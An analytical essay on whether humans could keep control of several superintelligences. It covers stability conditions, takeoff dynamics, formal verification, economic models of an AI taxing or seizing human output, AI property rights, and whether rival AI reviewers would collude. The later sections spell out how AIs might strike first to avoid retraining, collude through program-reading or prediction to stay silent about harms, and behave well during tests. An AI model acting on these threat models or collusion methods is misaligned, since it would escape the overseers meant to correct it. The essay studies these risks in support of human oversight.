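# Several superintelligences in one economy under human control: alignment, market rules and formal verification

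## A world with several superintelligences under human control

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all tasks that matter for economic or political power. Nobody has built one yet, and much of the writing about superintelligence describes a single system far more capable than any other. In a multipolar scenario, several comparably powerful systems exist and none dominates the rest. They would trade, work and compete in the same economy as billions of people, who could no longer follow most of what happened in it. The question is whether people could keep control, meaning the lasting ability to redirect, limit or stop the systems. Researchers have proposed mechanisms that range from market competition to mathematical proofs that an action is safe, and these fail in different ways.

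### Alice and SuperMind

The essay *What Success Might Look Like*, from the newsletter Working Through AI, illustrates this scenario with Alice, who runs a laboratory that maintains a superintelligence called SuperMind. One of its billions of copies, Bob, works as her assistant. Overnight, Bob goes through research that Alice could never follow and builds models and demonstrations to explain it. AIs from a different company check his plans and probe his intentions, and a human liaison officer, Charlie, also questions him. In the morning Alice reads the headline measures for each department, spends several hours with Bob's demonstrations, and is left with a few decisions to make. Her infrastructure department is building a huge data centre under a mountain range. She cannot understand the equipment inside, but she knows what the centre is for, how it will affect people and which choices are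 hers to make. The essay compares her to a consumer, who cannot make a product but can often tell when it does not work.

This may not amount to control, since nearly everything Alice knows about her company comes through Bob. The author concedes that Charlie would never catch a superintelligence that set out to deceive him, and relies on other AIs to catch it.

Several other things have also gone well before the story opens. A global institution manages the risk from AI, and the powerful parties agree on at least minimal precautions. Countries trust one another enough that nobody is planning a war. People have solved the technical problem of giving an AI the aims they choose for it. The story includes several classes of superintelligence because the author does not expect the leading laboratory to outpace the others quickly. Nearly all powerful AIs learn a common core of norms from a human-led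 international body, and no user can override the strictest of them. The author offers this world as a target and does not claim to predict it.

The essay treats having several classes as dispensable and invites sceptical readers to imagine a single class instead. That seems too quick. Bob's reviewers come from another company because, as the essay's notes explain, a model tends to find its own output more believable than a different model would. With only one class, copies of SuperMind would have to review SuperMind's output.

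### Survival, prosperity and control

Discussions often fail to distinguish between people surviving alongside superintelligences, living well alongside them, and controlling them. Animals in a well-run nature reserve survive and may live well, but they have no control over where its fences go.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) distinguishes the loss of human control from human extinction. It calls AI technology "prepotent" if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. Prepotent technology is also "unsurvivable" if it creates conditions in which the human species cannot live. Humanity could therefore lose control without anyone dying at the time, and might even keep some influence over what followed.

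Loss of control could still lead to human extinction. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow band of temperatures, while machines can run under the sea or on Mars. Critch and Krueger infer that an arbitrary prepotent system, meaning one that makes large changes nobody can stop, would most likely be unsurvivable, because those changes will eventually take away something humans need to live. After a loss of control, survival would depend on how much care the builders had taken beforehand.

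Their definition of an AI system covers any collection of automated decision-making units, whether the units cooperate or compete. A whole economy of superintelligences could thus be prepotent even if no single member is. This matters for Alice's story, which is set at the point where people can no longer force AI to do anything "off-script". Humans in her world can redirect the systems only because the systems accept redirection. This gives them weaker control than an off switch would, and most of the difficulty of the scenario is making that control last.

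Some people defend prosperity without human control, and the idea became openly disputed in late 2026. In the weekly newsletter *AI #197*, thezvi describes a debate over "handoverism", or handing the future over to AI, and opposes it even for AI that is well disposed towards people. thezvi nevertheless expects strong pressure towards a handover, because every known alternative looks worse in some way. Someone who cares only about how well people live might accept a handover if AI really did govern better. The best reply is that human values are vague and change, so whoever sets a superintelligence's aims will probably get something wrong, and people can correct the mistake only if they have kept control. They can also hand over control later if a perfect solution turns up, but they may never get it back once they do. Rejecting a handover does not protect against a slower loss of control,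 in which people keep the formal power to decide but gradually stop using it.

### What "stable" has to mean

The scenario must last longer than a year to be of much use, but requiring it to last for ever would be too strict. A workable definition of stability is that no participant gains by overturning the arrangement and small failures do not spread.

Some simple algebra makes the first part precise. Let V be what a participant expects from carrying on inside the arrangement, W what it would have after a successful takeover, L what a failed attempt would leave it with, and p the chance of success. The participant has no reason to try as long as

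V > pW + (1 − p)L.

If a takeover is worth twenty times as much as carrying on, and failure means losing everything, then the chance of success, p, has to stay below one in twenty for an attempt not to be worthwhile. Greater size raises p. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter on how civilisation might absorb artificial intelligences, bases much of its argument on relative size. An entity that is small compared with the rest of the world has an interest in upholding the framework through which it draws on everyone else's work, but once it grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger, the shared expectation of voluntary dealing can break down. The same inequality has to hold for coalitions and for the people involved, since a general or the owner of a laboratory may also have something to gain from a coup.

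For the second part, suppose that each failure causes r further failures on average. If r is below 1, the expected total, including the initial failure, is 1/(1 − r). That is two failures when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or above, the expected total has no limit. *What Success Might Look Like* sets a similar requirement, that a few malfunctioning or defecting AIs must never be strong enough to bring down the whole system. According to the paper, this will be easier to achieve if single copies fail rather than whole classes at once. Having several classes helps, but less than it first appears, because in Alice's world the same institution sets the core norms for almost every powerful AI, and an error in those norms would affect all the classes together.

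### One dominant system or several

Foresight Institute argues for many systems rather than one, first because even approaching a single dominant AI is dangerous. If a nuclear-armed country comes to believe that a rival will soon own an AI able to take over the world, it has a reason to strike first, even if such an AI is impossible to build. A dominant system that arrived peacefully would still impose its own goals on everybody, and philosophers have never settled what those goals ought to be. A framework with many systems would not need that agreement. The chapter's model is the United States Constitution, whose framers set institutions against one another and accepted the resulting friction in order to avoid tyranny.

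The engineer Eric Drexler's 2019 model of AI services describes how such a world might work. Present AI systems mostly perform a particular service in bounded time with bounded resources. AI research itself consists largely of narrow technical tasks, so specialised services could take it over, and the technology base would get better at producing new services without any one agent rewriting itself. The model plausibly explains how AI could become superintelligent in a distributed way, but it doesn't specify who owns the services that build other services. If one firm owned all of those, it would be hard to distinguish from a dominant system.

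The argument from first strikes can also be used against a world with several superintelligences. If several near-equal powers keep overtaking one another, they repeatedly have reason to fear that the next lead will be permanent. The essay about Alice avoids this problem only by assuming that nobody feels threatened enough to plan a war.

The argument that one system would pull ahead comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. An AI that is good at AI research improves itself, the improved version does the research faster, and it soon goes from human level to far beyond it. The first project to get there can disable the others before they catch up. Human conquerors are also slowed by followers who leak secrets or change sides, and an AI would not have this problem because its parts would all share its goals.

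If every laboratory's system improves by 10 per cent a month, a laboratory three months behind stays at about 75 per cent of the leader's level. But if self-improvement makes the monthly rate rise with the system's level, the leader always improves faster, and that percentage falls every month.

Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, answers Bostrom point by point. Wu argues that an AI's improvement may meet diminishing returns, and that rivals working from the same published science may reach the same breakthrough soon afterwards. Preventing someone else's domination also usually takes less time than achieving one's own. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in 1945, but the country did not gain control of the world. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Wu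 accepts Bostrom's point that the constraints on a human government would hold back an AI less. Wu also expects energy and hardware limits to slow a leading AI, but they would slow its rivals too. The dissertation establishes that a multipolar outcome cannot be ruled out, and this modest conclusion is probably right.

Present competition offers some evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-4 had led its Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, for roughly a year after March 2023. The next longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* gives the full count of 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The lead changed again when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released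 on 9 November, scored 174 and passed the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the same model overtook one of Google's on a different index. Epoch AI estimates that models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

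This evidence fits the multipolar picture but supports it only weakly. The 17 changes are changes of model, and both the old and new leaders can come from the same company. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories since GPT-4. Some of the changes may be close to ties. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are 0.3 points apart, with margins of uncertainty more than ten points wide. The leader also depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 164 for software engineering and an earlier Claude 167. The contenders are also less independent than they appear from a list of company names, because 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

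A more serious weakness is that the count covers a period in which human researchers still set the direction of most AI work, while Bostrom's argument concerns what happens after that. In the newsletter report *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, Linford (2026) writes that outside evaluators found Anthropic's pace had doubled. Linford also mentions a model the company had not released, which would not appear in any public ranking of released models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point on whether AI is speeding up AI research. If progress accelerates, a four-month lag will mean a larger difference in ability than it does now. OpenAI's year in the lead during 2023 did not bring it close to dominance, but a year's lead with a superintelligence could.

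### Alignment and formal verification

Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and conduct match what its designers or society intend. This definition leaves open whose intentions count. The principal, the person or body on whose behalf an AI acts, may be a single user, her company or the public, and their wishes will sometimes conflict. The problem grows with several superintelligences, because each could serve its own principal faithfully while their combined activity harmed everyone. Critch and Krueger similarly warn that the combined behaviour of many interacting systems could cause a catastrophe. People also have to choose whether to fix the systems' aims or keep revising them.

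Formal verification means proving mathematically that a precisely described system meets a precisely stated requirement. Take a program of two lines that decides how much a bank machine pays out:

```
if amount > balance:  pay = 0
else:                 pay = amount
```

The requirement, or specification, is that `pay` never exceeds `balance`, provided the balance is zero or more. The proof has two cases. If the amount is greater than the balance, the machine pays 0, which is no more than the balance. Otherwise the machine pays the amount, which is at most the balance. The proof covers every possible withdrawal, whereas a tester could try a million and still miss one.

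Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a small program called a proof checker can check one mechanically. This matters when the prover is much cleverer than the person who needs the assurance. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Reading those lines at one per second, without sleep, would take about 200 days. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Foresight Institute imagines AIs proving things about one another's source code, so that each knows in advance how the other will respond to an offer.

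The bank machine also has a fault that the proof does not rule out. If someone enters an amount of minus 50, the program "pays" minus 50, which is no more than the balance. The proof is still correct, but the customer may be 50 poorer because nobody wrote into the specification that a payment cannot be negative. Nor does the proof show that the stored balance matches the money actually in the account. Showing that requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the program's numbers relate to things outside it.

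### Where a safeguard can act

Suppose that SuperMind, while designing the data centre under the mountains, finds that the cheapest way to cool the machines is to divert a river that supplies several towns with drinking water. Five things could stop it from doing this.

Incentives would stop the diversion if it cost the company more in damages and lost trade than it saved on cooling. Other AIs could stop it if a rival company's reviewers noticed the plan and reported it instead of asking for a share of the water. SuperMind's own aims might rule the plan out from the start, in which case Alice would never hear of it. Institutions could stop it if a human authority held the rights to the river, understood the company's request, and still had the power to refuse. Or the controller on the sluice gates could check each action and open them only for a command that came with a proof that the flow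 to the towns would stay above a stated level. This check would not depend on SuperMind's motives, but somebody would have to state the right level, and the model of the river would have to be accurate.

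## Whether competition gives a superintelligence reason to spare humans

A court can make diverting the river too expensive for SuperMind's company, as long as the company has to obey the court. A superintelligence that was stronger than any government and cared nothing for people would have a less obvious reason to hold back. The economist Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that it would often hold back anyway, for much the same reasons that human rulers have taxed their subjects every year instead of robbing them once.

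Thompson's AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, people own the zinc, and human welfare counts for nothing in its plans. Thompson works through four cases, weakening the human position each time. Most of the payoffs recur:

| What happens in a period | The AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys zinc at the market price | E | their best result |
| The AI takes everything and nobody responds | S | −H |
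| The AI takes everything, and people recover the zinc and punish it | −P | −C |
| The AI takes a limited share | T | −h |
| People live under a rival AI, having fled after a total seizure | s | −f |

### When people can punish theft

Governments in the first case can still recover stolen zinc and punish the AI with fines, limits on its electricity and computing power, or loss of internet access. The AI gains more from unpunished theft (S) than from buying (E), and more from buying than from punished theft (−P), so S > E > −P. It will therefore buy if it expects punishment. It will expect punishment only if people would rather punish than put up with the loss, which requires the cost of responding (C) to be smaller than the harm from the theft (H).

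If a theft costs people 5 and a response costs 3, they would respond, and the AI foresees this and buys its zinc instead. If the response costs 8, they would not respond, so the AI steals. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because perfect policing would cost too much. That comparison is a little too reassuring, because the two sides meet only once in this case. Thompson therefore does not consider an AI that keeps every theft slightly below the cost of a response and steals a thousand times. To deter that, people would have to notice the thefts and respond to them as a single offence.

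### Taking a little or taking everything

Next, Thompson supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that other, equally strong superintelligences each control their own territory. People who lose everything can move part of their production to a rival's territory, and the local AI would then collect only s in every later period. It can instead skim, taking T and leaving people enough to make staying worthwhile. People lose less to skimming than they would under the rival, and less under the rival than to repeated robbery, so they stay if the AI skims and flee if it takes everything. Thompson ranks the AI's payoffs S > T > s > E. The AI never buys from people, because it can take what they have without paying.

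Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value to the AI today of one unit of zinc in the next period. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values ten units next period as much as nine now. Skimming for ever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ),

while taking everything at once is worth

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ).

Skimming is at least as good when T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

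δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose that S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1. An AI that skims gives up 6 units now and gains 3 in every later period. The inequality becomes 9δ ≥ 6, so δ must be at least 0.67. If T is only 2, the AI gives up 8 units now to gain 1 in each later period, and δ must be at least 0.89. If T is 1, it gives up 9 units now and gains nothing later, so no degree of patience protects people.

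T falls as human output becomes less valuable to the AI. People may mine as much zinc as ever, but an AI that can extract zinc more cheaply itself has less use for theirs. S need not fall at the same rate, because a total seizure may also give the AI land, machinery and power stations.

In Thompson's third case, people can't leave, perhaps because they have nowhere to go, one AI is far stronger than its rivals, or the AIs act together. The AI then has what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest: everything people will ever produce is in effect its property, so it bears the loss when they produce less. After a total seizure, people would have little reason to mine more zinc, and what the AI could take later would again fall to s. T is now a tax, but the inequality stays the same. Thompson thinks such an AI might even limit its own powers. Human rulers have sometimes done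 this to encourage investment, and an AI that committed itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share might collect more in the long run.

If a period lasts a year, an AI with a δ of 0.67 would turn down any investment that returned less than 50 per cent, which is very impatient by human standards. At a δ of 0.89, it would require a return of about 12.5 per cent, as many ordinary companies do. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to exceed such thresholds easily, since it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan.

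But δ also has to include the chance that the AI will still hold its territory in the next period. An AI that cares about the future as much as the present, but has a 15 per cent chance in each period of losing its territory to a rival, should act on a δ of 0.85. With T at 2, it would take everything. A rival that might welcome refugees gives the local AI a reason for restraint, but competition protects people only if the competing AIs are secure in what they hold. An AI that might be invaded has a reason to take what it can now.

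Some safety researchers want to build short-sighted AIs, which would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that a powerful short-sighted AI would also have less reason to leave people anything. This follows from the role of patience in the model, but short-sighted designs are meant to ensure that people can still switch AIs off. That corresponds to Thompson's case with credible sanctions, where patience plays no part. The warning applies if the design fails and people can no longer switch the AI off.

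### Payment in advance

In the last case, many AIs have a weak claim on the same people, and each expects only one chance to take anything. Thompson adapts Peter Leeson's 2007 model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. In the model, people move first. If they mine zinc to sell, the AI takes it all, so they mine only what they need themselves. That leaves almost nothing to steal, so the AI can get a large amount only by paying first and collecting later.

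Let I be what the AI gets by ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere, and let β be the value today of one unit that arrives later. Thompson now ranks the payoffs S > E > I > s. Buying on credit is worth βE, so the AI pays in advance when

βE ≥ I, or β ≥ I/E.

If E is 5 and I is 2, β has to be at least 0.4. If the AI finds a better source elsewhere and I rises to 4.5, β has to be at least 0.9. If β is below the threshold, the AI leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence level.

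This is a surprisingly good result for people, although Thompson presents it as the bleakest case. When the AI does pay, they receive the market price, which is better than living under a patient ruler who taxes them. But the result seems to depend on leaving out two possibilities. First, an AI strong enough to take all the zinc could presumably also order people to mine it and hurt those who refused. Second, people who have already been paid may prefer not to do the work. Thompson has them keep their promise because the AI would otherwise seize what little they own, but the payoffs leave out the labour they would save by breaking it. The less they own, the less the AI can gain by robbing them, and the weaker its threat to punish a broken promise.

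### Whether people remain worth keeping

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave. But these protections partly depend on each other. The condition for skimming includes the AI's patience, δ, so an impatient AI takes everything even when people can leave, and leaving helps only those who survive the first period. Thompson also assumes throughout that people keep producing something the AI wants. In the cases of flight and taxation, this assumption is implicit in the ranking T > s.

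The value of human output could decline steadily. If S, T and s all shrink by 30 per cent each period, an AI with a δ of 0.9 should act as if its δ were 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, which is too low even when T starts at 4. If S holds its value while T falls, the AI might skim for many years and then seize everything once skimming was no longer the better option, so decades of good treatment would be weak evidence that it would last.

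A further problem is that Thompson assumes the AI can collect only the reduced output of impoverished people after a total seizure. It could instead clear the land and use it, along with the water and energy, to earn r in each period. Replacing s with r gives δ(S − r) ≥ S − T, which no δ below 1 satisfies unless T is greater than r. People must therefore yield more to the AI than the same resources would without them. With S at 10 and T at 4, an r of 3 raises the threshold for δ to 0.86, and an r of 4 removes the protection entirely.

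Thompson relies here on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article, illustrates it with a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she does better to pay an accountant $300 to do it in an hour. Similarly, an AI whose only aim is to discover prime numbers might hire people to maintain its servers. It could do the maintenance better, but steering robots would take computing power away from finding primes. The better it became at finding primes, the more it would lose by doing anything else, so greater ability could even increase its gains from trade.

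The argument works only while the AI is short of something that people do not use up. As Salib and Goldstein point out, people can live without specialised chips, so an AI that was short of chips might hire them and pay in food or medicine. An AI that was short of energy would do better to take over the world's power production and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might end the energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But it could then run short of land, or of places to release its heat, and people need land and tolerable temperatures too.

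Comparative advantage also shows only that both sides would gain at some wage, not that anyone could live on it. Suppose that a technician's work saves the AI computing worth 3 units a day, while the farmland and water that keep her alive would support computing worth 5 if the AI used them. As long as she owns the farm, the AI gains by hiring her for anything below 3. If it can take the farm, it is better off by 2 a day without her. The lawyer doesn't face this choice with her accountant because she cannot take the accountant's house. Comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people whose property is already secure, but it does not protect that property.

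Salib and Goldstein think people may also stay better than AIs at a few jobs for longer than most expect, because training data for some tasks are scarce and robots may handle delicate work badly. They expect this advantage to end eventually.

An AI might be so self-sufficient that it wants nothing from people and harms them only through side effects such as pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, and that greater harm would give them a stronger incentive to find a way to pay. But if people have nothing the AI wants, they can't pay it, however strong their incentive.

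Flight also has weaknesses. The local AI keeps the land and its minerals, such as zinc, even if everybody leaves. An AI that no army can resist could also close the border. Flight also requires a rival AI that wants the refugees. Thompson assumes that the rival would take less from them than the local AI, perhaps because it needs less zinc, is more benevolent, or has a comparative advantage in stealing. AIs competing for productive workers might well offer them better terms. But the AIs would probably have similar technology, so human labour would lose its value to all of them at about the same time, and the offers would stop. The AIs could also agree to charge the same tax or send refugees back, which would leave people as trapped as under a single ruler.

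### Contracts and property for AIs

To keep humans safe, Salib and Goldstein propose making property secure for both humans and AIs. The law would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. The argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

They begin with the present law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. A company that finds its AI's aims only partly in line with its own will want to replace or retrain it, and the police and courts will support the company. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, and people who foresee that have a reason to strike sooner. Salib and Goldstein give the two sides illustrative payoffs:

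| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and AIs each get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

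A law against deleting AIs would not reliably solve the problem. People would still make the AIs work for them, but would leave them enough to make obedience better than war. Obedience must bring the AIs more than 1,000, and exploitation must leave people with more than 3,000. Together these require more than 4,000, so a one-sided victory worth 5,000 can cover both, but one worth 3,999 cannot. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, because people would have to give something up for as long as they kept it.

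Contracts are different because each one benefits both sides. A court can enforce an agreement to supply a vaccine in return for computing time, but it can't enforce a promise not to destroy each other, because no court would remain after a breach. In the model, each side earns 3 per trade, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. Trade therefore raises V, the value of carrying on, in the stability condition V > pW + (1 − p)L.

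Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of this calculation and write that it would generally just increase the number of trades required. That is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each side values the next trade at 99.9 per cent of the present one, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999), or 3,000, so no number of trades will reach 5,000. Each side would have to value the next trade at more than 99.94 per cent of the present one. AIs that trade many times a day may meet that condition easily, provided that the trades keep their value. The model also works only if the future has no known end. If the AIs know the day when they will no longer need anything from people, attacking on that day becomes worthwhile, people can see it coming, and the reasons for keeping the peace before then begin to weaken.

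Fear of attack can lead both sides to fight even when both would gain more from peace. A side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If continued trade is worth 6,000, an AI does better by attacking once it thinks the chance of a human attack is above one half. If trade is worth 5,100, that threshold falls to about 9 per cent. Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains a possible equilibrium, and see legal rights partly as a way for people to show that they intend to trade.

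Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But nobody in these studies could replace the other side's workers by making copies of themselves, so the studies provide little evidence about trade with a superintelligence. The article also gives a historical counterexample, in which the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of being secretly Jewish, and trade suffered across the country. The Inquisition used the seized assets to find more victims, while much of the loss fell on others. An AI that controls only part of an economy could likewise benefit from seizing assets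 while others bear much of the loss.

Rights would also make AIs richer, and money buys weapons, influence and research. In the stability condition, this may raise both V and p, the chance of a successful takeover. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights matter only for AIs of moderate power, a wide range around human ability. People can control weaker AIs without giving them rights. An AI that could win with almost no loss to itself would attack whether or not it had rights ("We are dead either way"). Between these extremes, they expect war if AIs have no rights, so at worst rights would delay it.

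Delay can be dangerous, though, because an AI could use the time to grow from moderate to overwhelming power, and people might lose a war that they could have won earlier. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and would attach duties to the rights. AIs would not be allowed to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would also have no right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. People would invest in their own defences. Even an imperfect off switch would help, as would a system that crippled the production of advanced chips after a takeover, because either would leave an AI with less to gain from attacking.

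These measures have to keep up with the AI's strength, as a simple calculation by Salib and Goldstein shows. Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side is equally likely to win. Each side can then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so any peace that gives both more than 40 per cent is better for both. If the AI would instead win 99 times out of 100 and war would destroy only 1 per cent, it could expect 98 per cent from fighting, and people could keep no more than about 2 per cent in any peace it would accept.

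The proposal is less suited to an economy with several superintelligences, because Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player whose only trading partner is humanity. Several superintelligences could trade with one another, and would have good reason to maintain courts and property rights for that purpose, but those rights need not extend to people. The proposal also takes away some human control at the outset, since a company could no longer switch off its AI whenever it wanted. Salib and Goldstein concede that AI rights might be hard to withdraw once AIs were part of everyday life, but they expect people to unite against those rights after a sufficiently frightening event, such as a failed takeover. This would help only if the first serious takeover attempt failed.

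### Survival without control

People who can punish an AI for theft have some control over it. Those who can only flee may choose between rulers but cannot direct them. Under a single patient ruler, they have no moves left in the game, and Thompson describes them as "at the whim of ASI". People who insist on payment in advance can refuse to work, which gives them some bargaining power, but they cannot stop the AI from doing anything else.

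Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if this increased what its slaves produced over time, and would avoid cruelty that reduced it. Thompson calls this a shield, but it protects people only as far as they are productive. Children might count as an investment, but the model gives the AI no reason to look after someone too old or too ill to work again.

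The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Thompson quotes, warned that sufficiently capable AI systems could leave humans "permanently disempowered". Thompson gives reasons to think this need not mean extinction, but humans remain disempowered in every case without credible sanctions. If SuperMind ruled without facing such sanctions, the towns would keep their drinking water only as long as their inhabitants were worth more to it than cheaper cooling, and the inhabitants would have nobody to appeal to when that changed.

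## Whether rival superintelligences would check one another or combine

Alice's company relies on AIs from another firm to catch SuperMind if it tries to deceive people. This works only if those AIs can detect the deception and would rather report it than make a deal with SuperMind. Switching to a rival AI likewise protects people only if the rivals have no such deal.

### Reviewers with something to gain

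Suppose SuperMind has to submit its plan for the river to AIs built by three other firms before it can act. Each reviewer earns a payment for any harm it reports and can substantiate, and pays a penalty for false alarms, because otherwise it would object to everything. The reviewers' firms compete with Alice's for customers, which gives them another reason to expose the diversion.

People have to judge the reports, but this is often easier than finding the harm themselves. Alice might never notice one pipe in a plan of several million pages, but once a reviewer points to it, a hydrologist can work out what it would do to the towns' water. Other claims are harder to settle. If a reviewer says that a new material will poison the soil in forty years and SuperMind denies it, people can only ask more AIs or wait.

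Eric Drexler, who devised the model of AI services, would build this kind of rivalry into every large project. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes that AI models compete to write and criticise plans, while people choose between the plans, advised by other competing systems. Specialised agents then carry out the work in small steps, and separate systems monitor it and report to people, who can revise the plan. No single part has to be trustworthy, as long as the parts do not collude against the people they serve or against others.

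### When collusion should fail

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) sets out the conditions that help or hinder collusion, and his 2022 essay "Applying superintelligence without collusion" returns to them. The aim is to find circumstances in which collusion would be a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligence. Drexler recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

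| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| few systems have to take part | many systems have to take part |
| it works even if some refuse | a single refusal ruins it |
| the systems have similar histories and aims | they have different histories and opposed aims |
| any two systems can communicate | information flows only through a few fixed channels |
| they deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others do | each makes a single decision and sees little of the others |
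| all of them know that these conditions hold | they share little knowledge of their situation |

Drexler argues that designers have ordinary reasons to choose the options in the right-hand column. Different systems produce a wider range of proposals, and critics with competing roles find more mistakes. A fixed model that answers each question without remembering the last one gives more stable results, and it cannot return a favour because it does not remember receiving one.

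The second row matters most when there are many reviewers. Suppose one report is enough to expose a plot, and each of 20 reviewers has a 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With 100 reviewers it is 0.6 per cent. But 20 copies of one model, given the same evidence, would probably all make the same choice, so the chance would stay near 95 per cent. Drexler accepts that copies might support one another's deceptions, and he would often count them as a single source of information.

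These conditions suit a panel of question-answering systems better than an economy. Superintelligences in an economy trade with one another repeatedly, see one another's prices and have to communicate. Alice also wants Bob to remember yesterday's work. People could still keep the reviewers apart from the systems that trade, and limit what each reviewer remembers, but this would make the reviewers less useful.

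### A bargain between programs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, thinks Drexler's arrangement would fail against systems much cleverer than its designers. If 20 superintelligences can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he thinks it is hubris to expect a human scheme to make them choose betrayal. Each could model the others and cooperate if it judged them likely enough to do the same. They could do this without exchanging messages, so cutting off communication between them might not stop them. People would be left out because they cannot model a superintelligence well enough to predict what it will do.

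A small prisoner's dilemma shows how this could work. X and Y, built by rival firms, review each other's plans, and both plans would harm people. Each reviewer can report the other's plan or stay silent:

| | Y stays silent | Y reports |
|---|---|---|
| **X stays silent** | 3 each | X 0, Y 5 |
| **X reports** | X 5, Y 0 | 1 each |

Whatever Y does, X gets more by reporting, and the same is true for Y. Both therefore report, and people stop both plans. But suppose that X and Y each leave the decision to a program that can read the other's program first:

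```
if other_program == this_program:  stay silent
else:                              report
```

If X and Y both use such a program, the two programs match and stay silent, so X and Y get 3 each. If X switches to a program that always reports, the programs no longer match, so Y's program reports too and X gets 1. Neither side gains by changing its program, so the agreement to stay silent needs no outside enforcement.

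This rule is fragile, because a single extra space would make the programs differ. A sturdier program stays silent if it can find a proof that the other will stay silent. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves the apparent circularity of each program waiting for the other. Let S be the statement that both programs stay silent. If S had a proof, each program could use it to show that the other would stay silent, so both would stay silent and S would be true. Löb's theorem says that if a logical system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. S therefore has a proof, and both programs will find it if they search for long enough, even if the rest of their code is different.

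Present AI models consist of billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet read these as one reads a short program. Y would also need to know that X was really running the program it had shown. But a good prediction could replace the proof. Suppose that X stays silent only if it predicts that Y will, and that X's predictions are right with probability a. Y can expect 3a from silence and a + 5(1 − a) from reporting. Silence is better when

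3a > 5 − 4a, or a > 5/7.

X's predictions need to be right only a little over 71 per cent of the time for silence to be the better choice. People can raise this threshold by paying for reports. A payment of 1 raises it to 86 per cent, and a payment above 2 makes reporting better even if X predicts perfectly. The payment needed rises with the stakes. If joint silence gave the AIs control of the economy and was worth 30 to each, people would have to offer more than 29.

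None of this shows that superintelligences would reach such a bargain. Two programs that always report are also stable, because neither gains by being the only one to switch to silence. Yudkowsky accepts that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would include one that betrayed the rest. Drexler claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, and says that dismissing the approach would require something like a theorem. Both could be right. But the builders would have to know whether their own set would combine, and superintelligences that planned to combine later would have a strong reason to behave well during tests.

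Yudkowsky's second objection to AIs that spy on one another is that they have to be good at thinking about other minds and deception. He would rather build an AI for a narrow engineering task and shut the project down if the AI began to reason about such things.

### What the parties need in common

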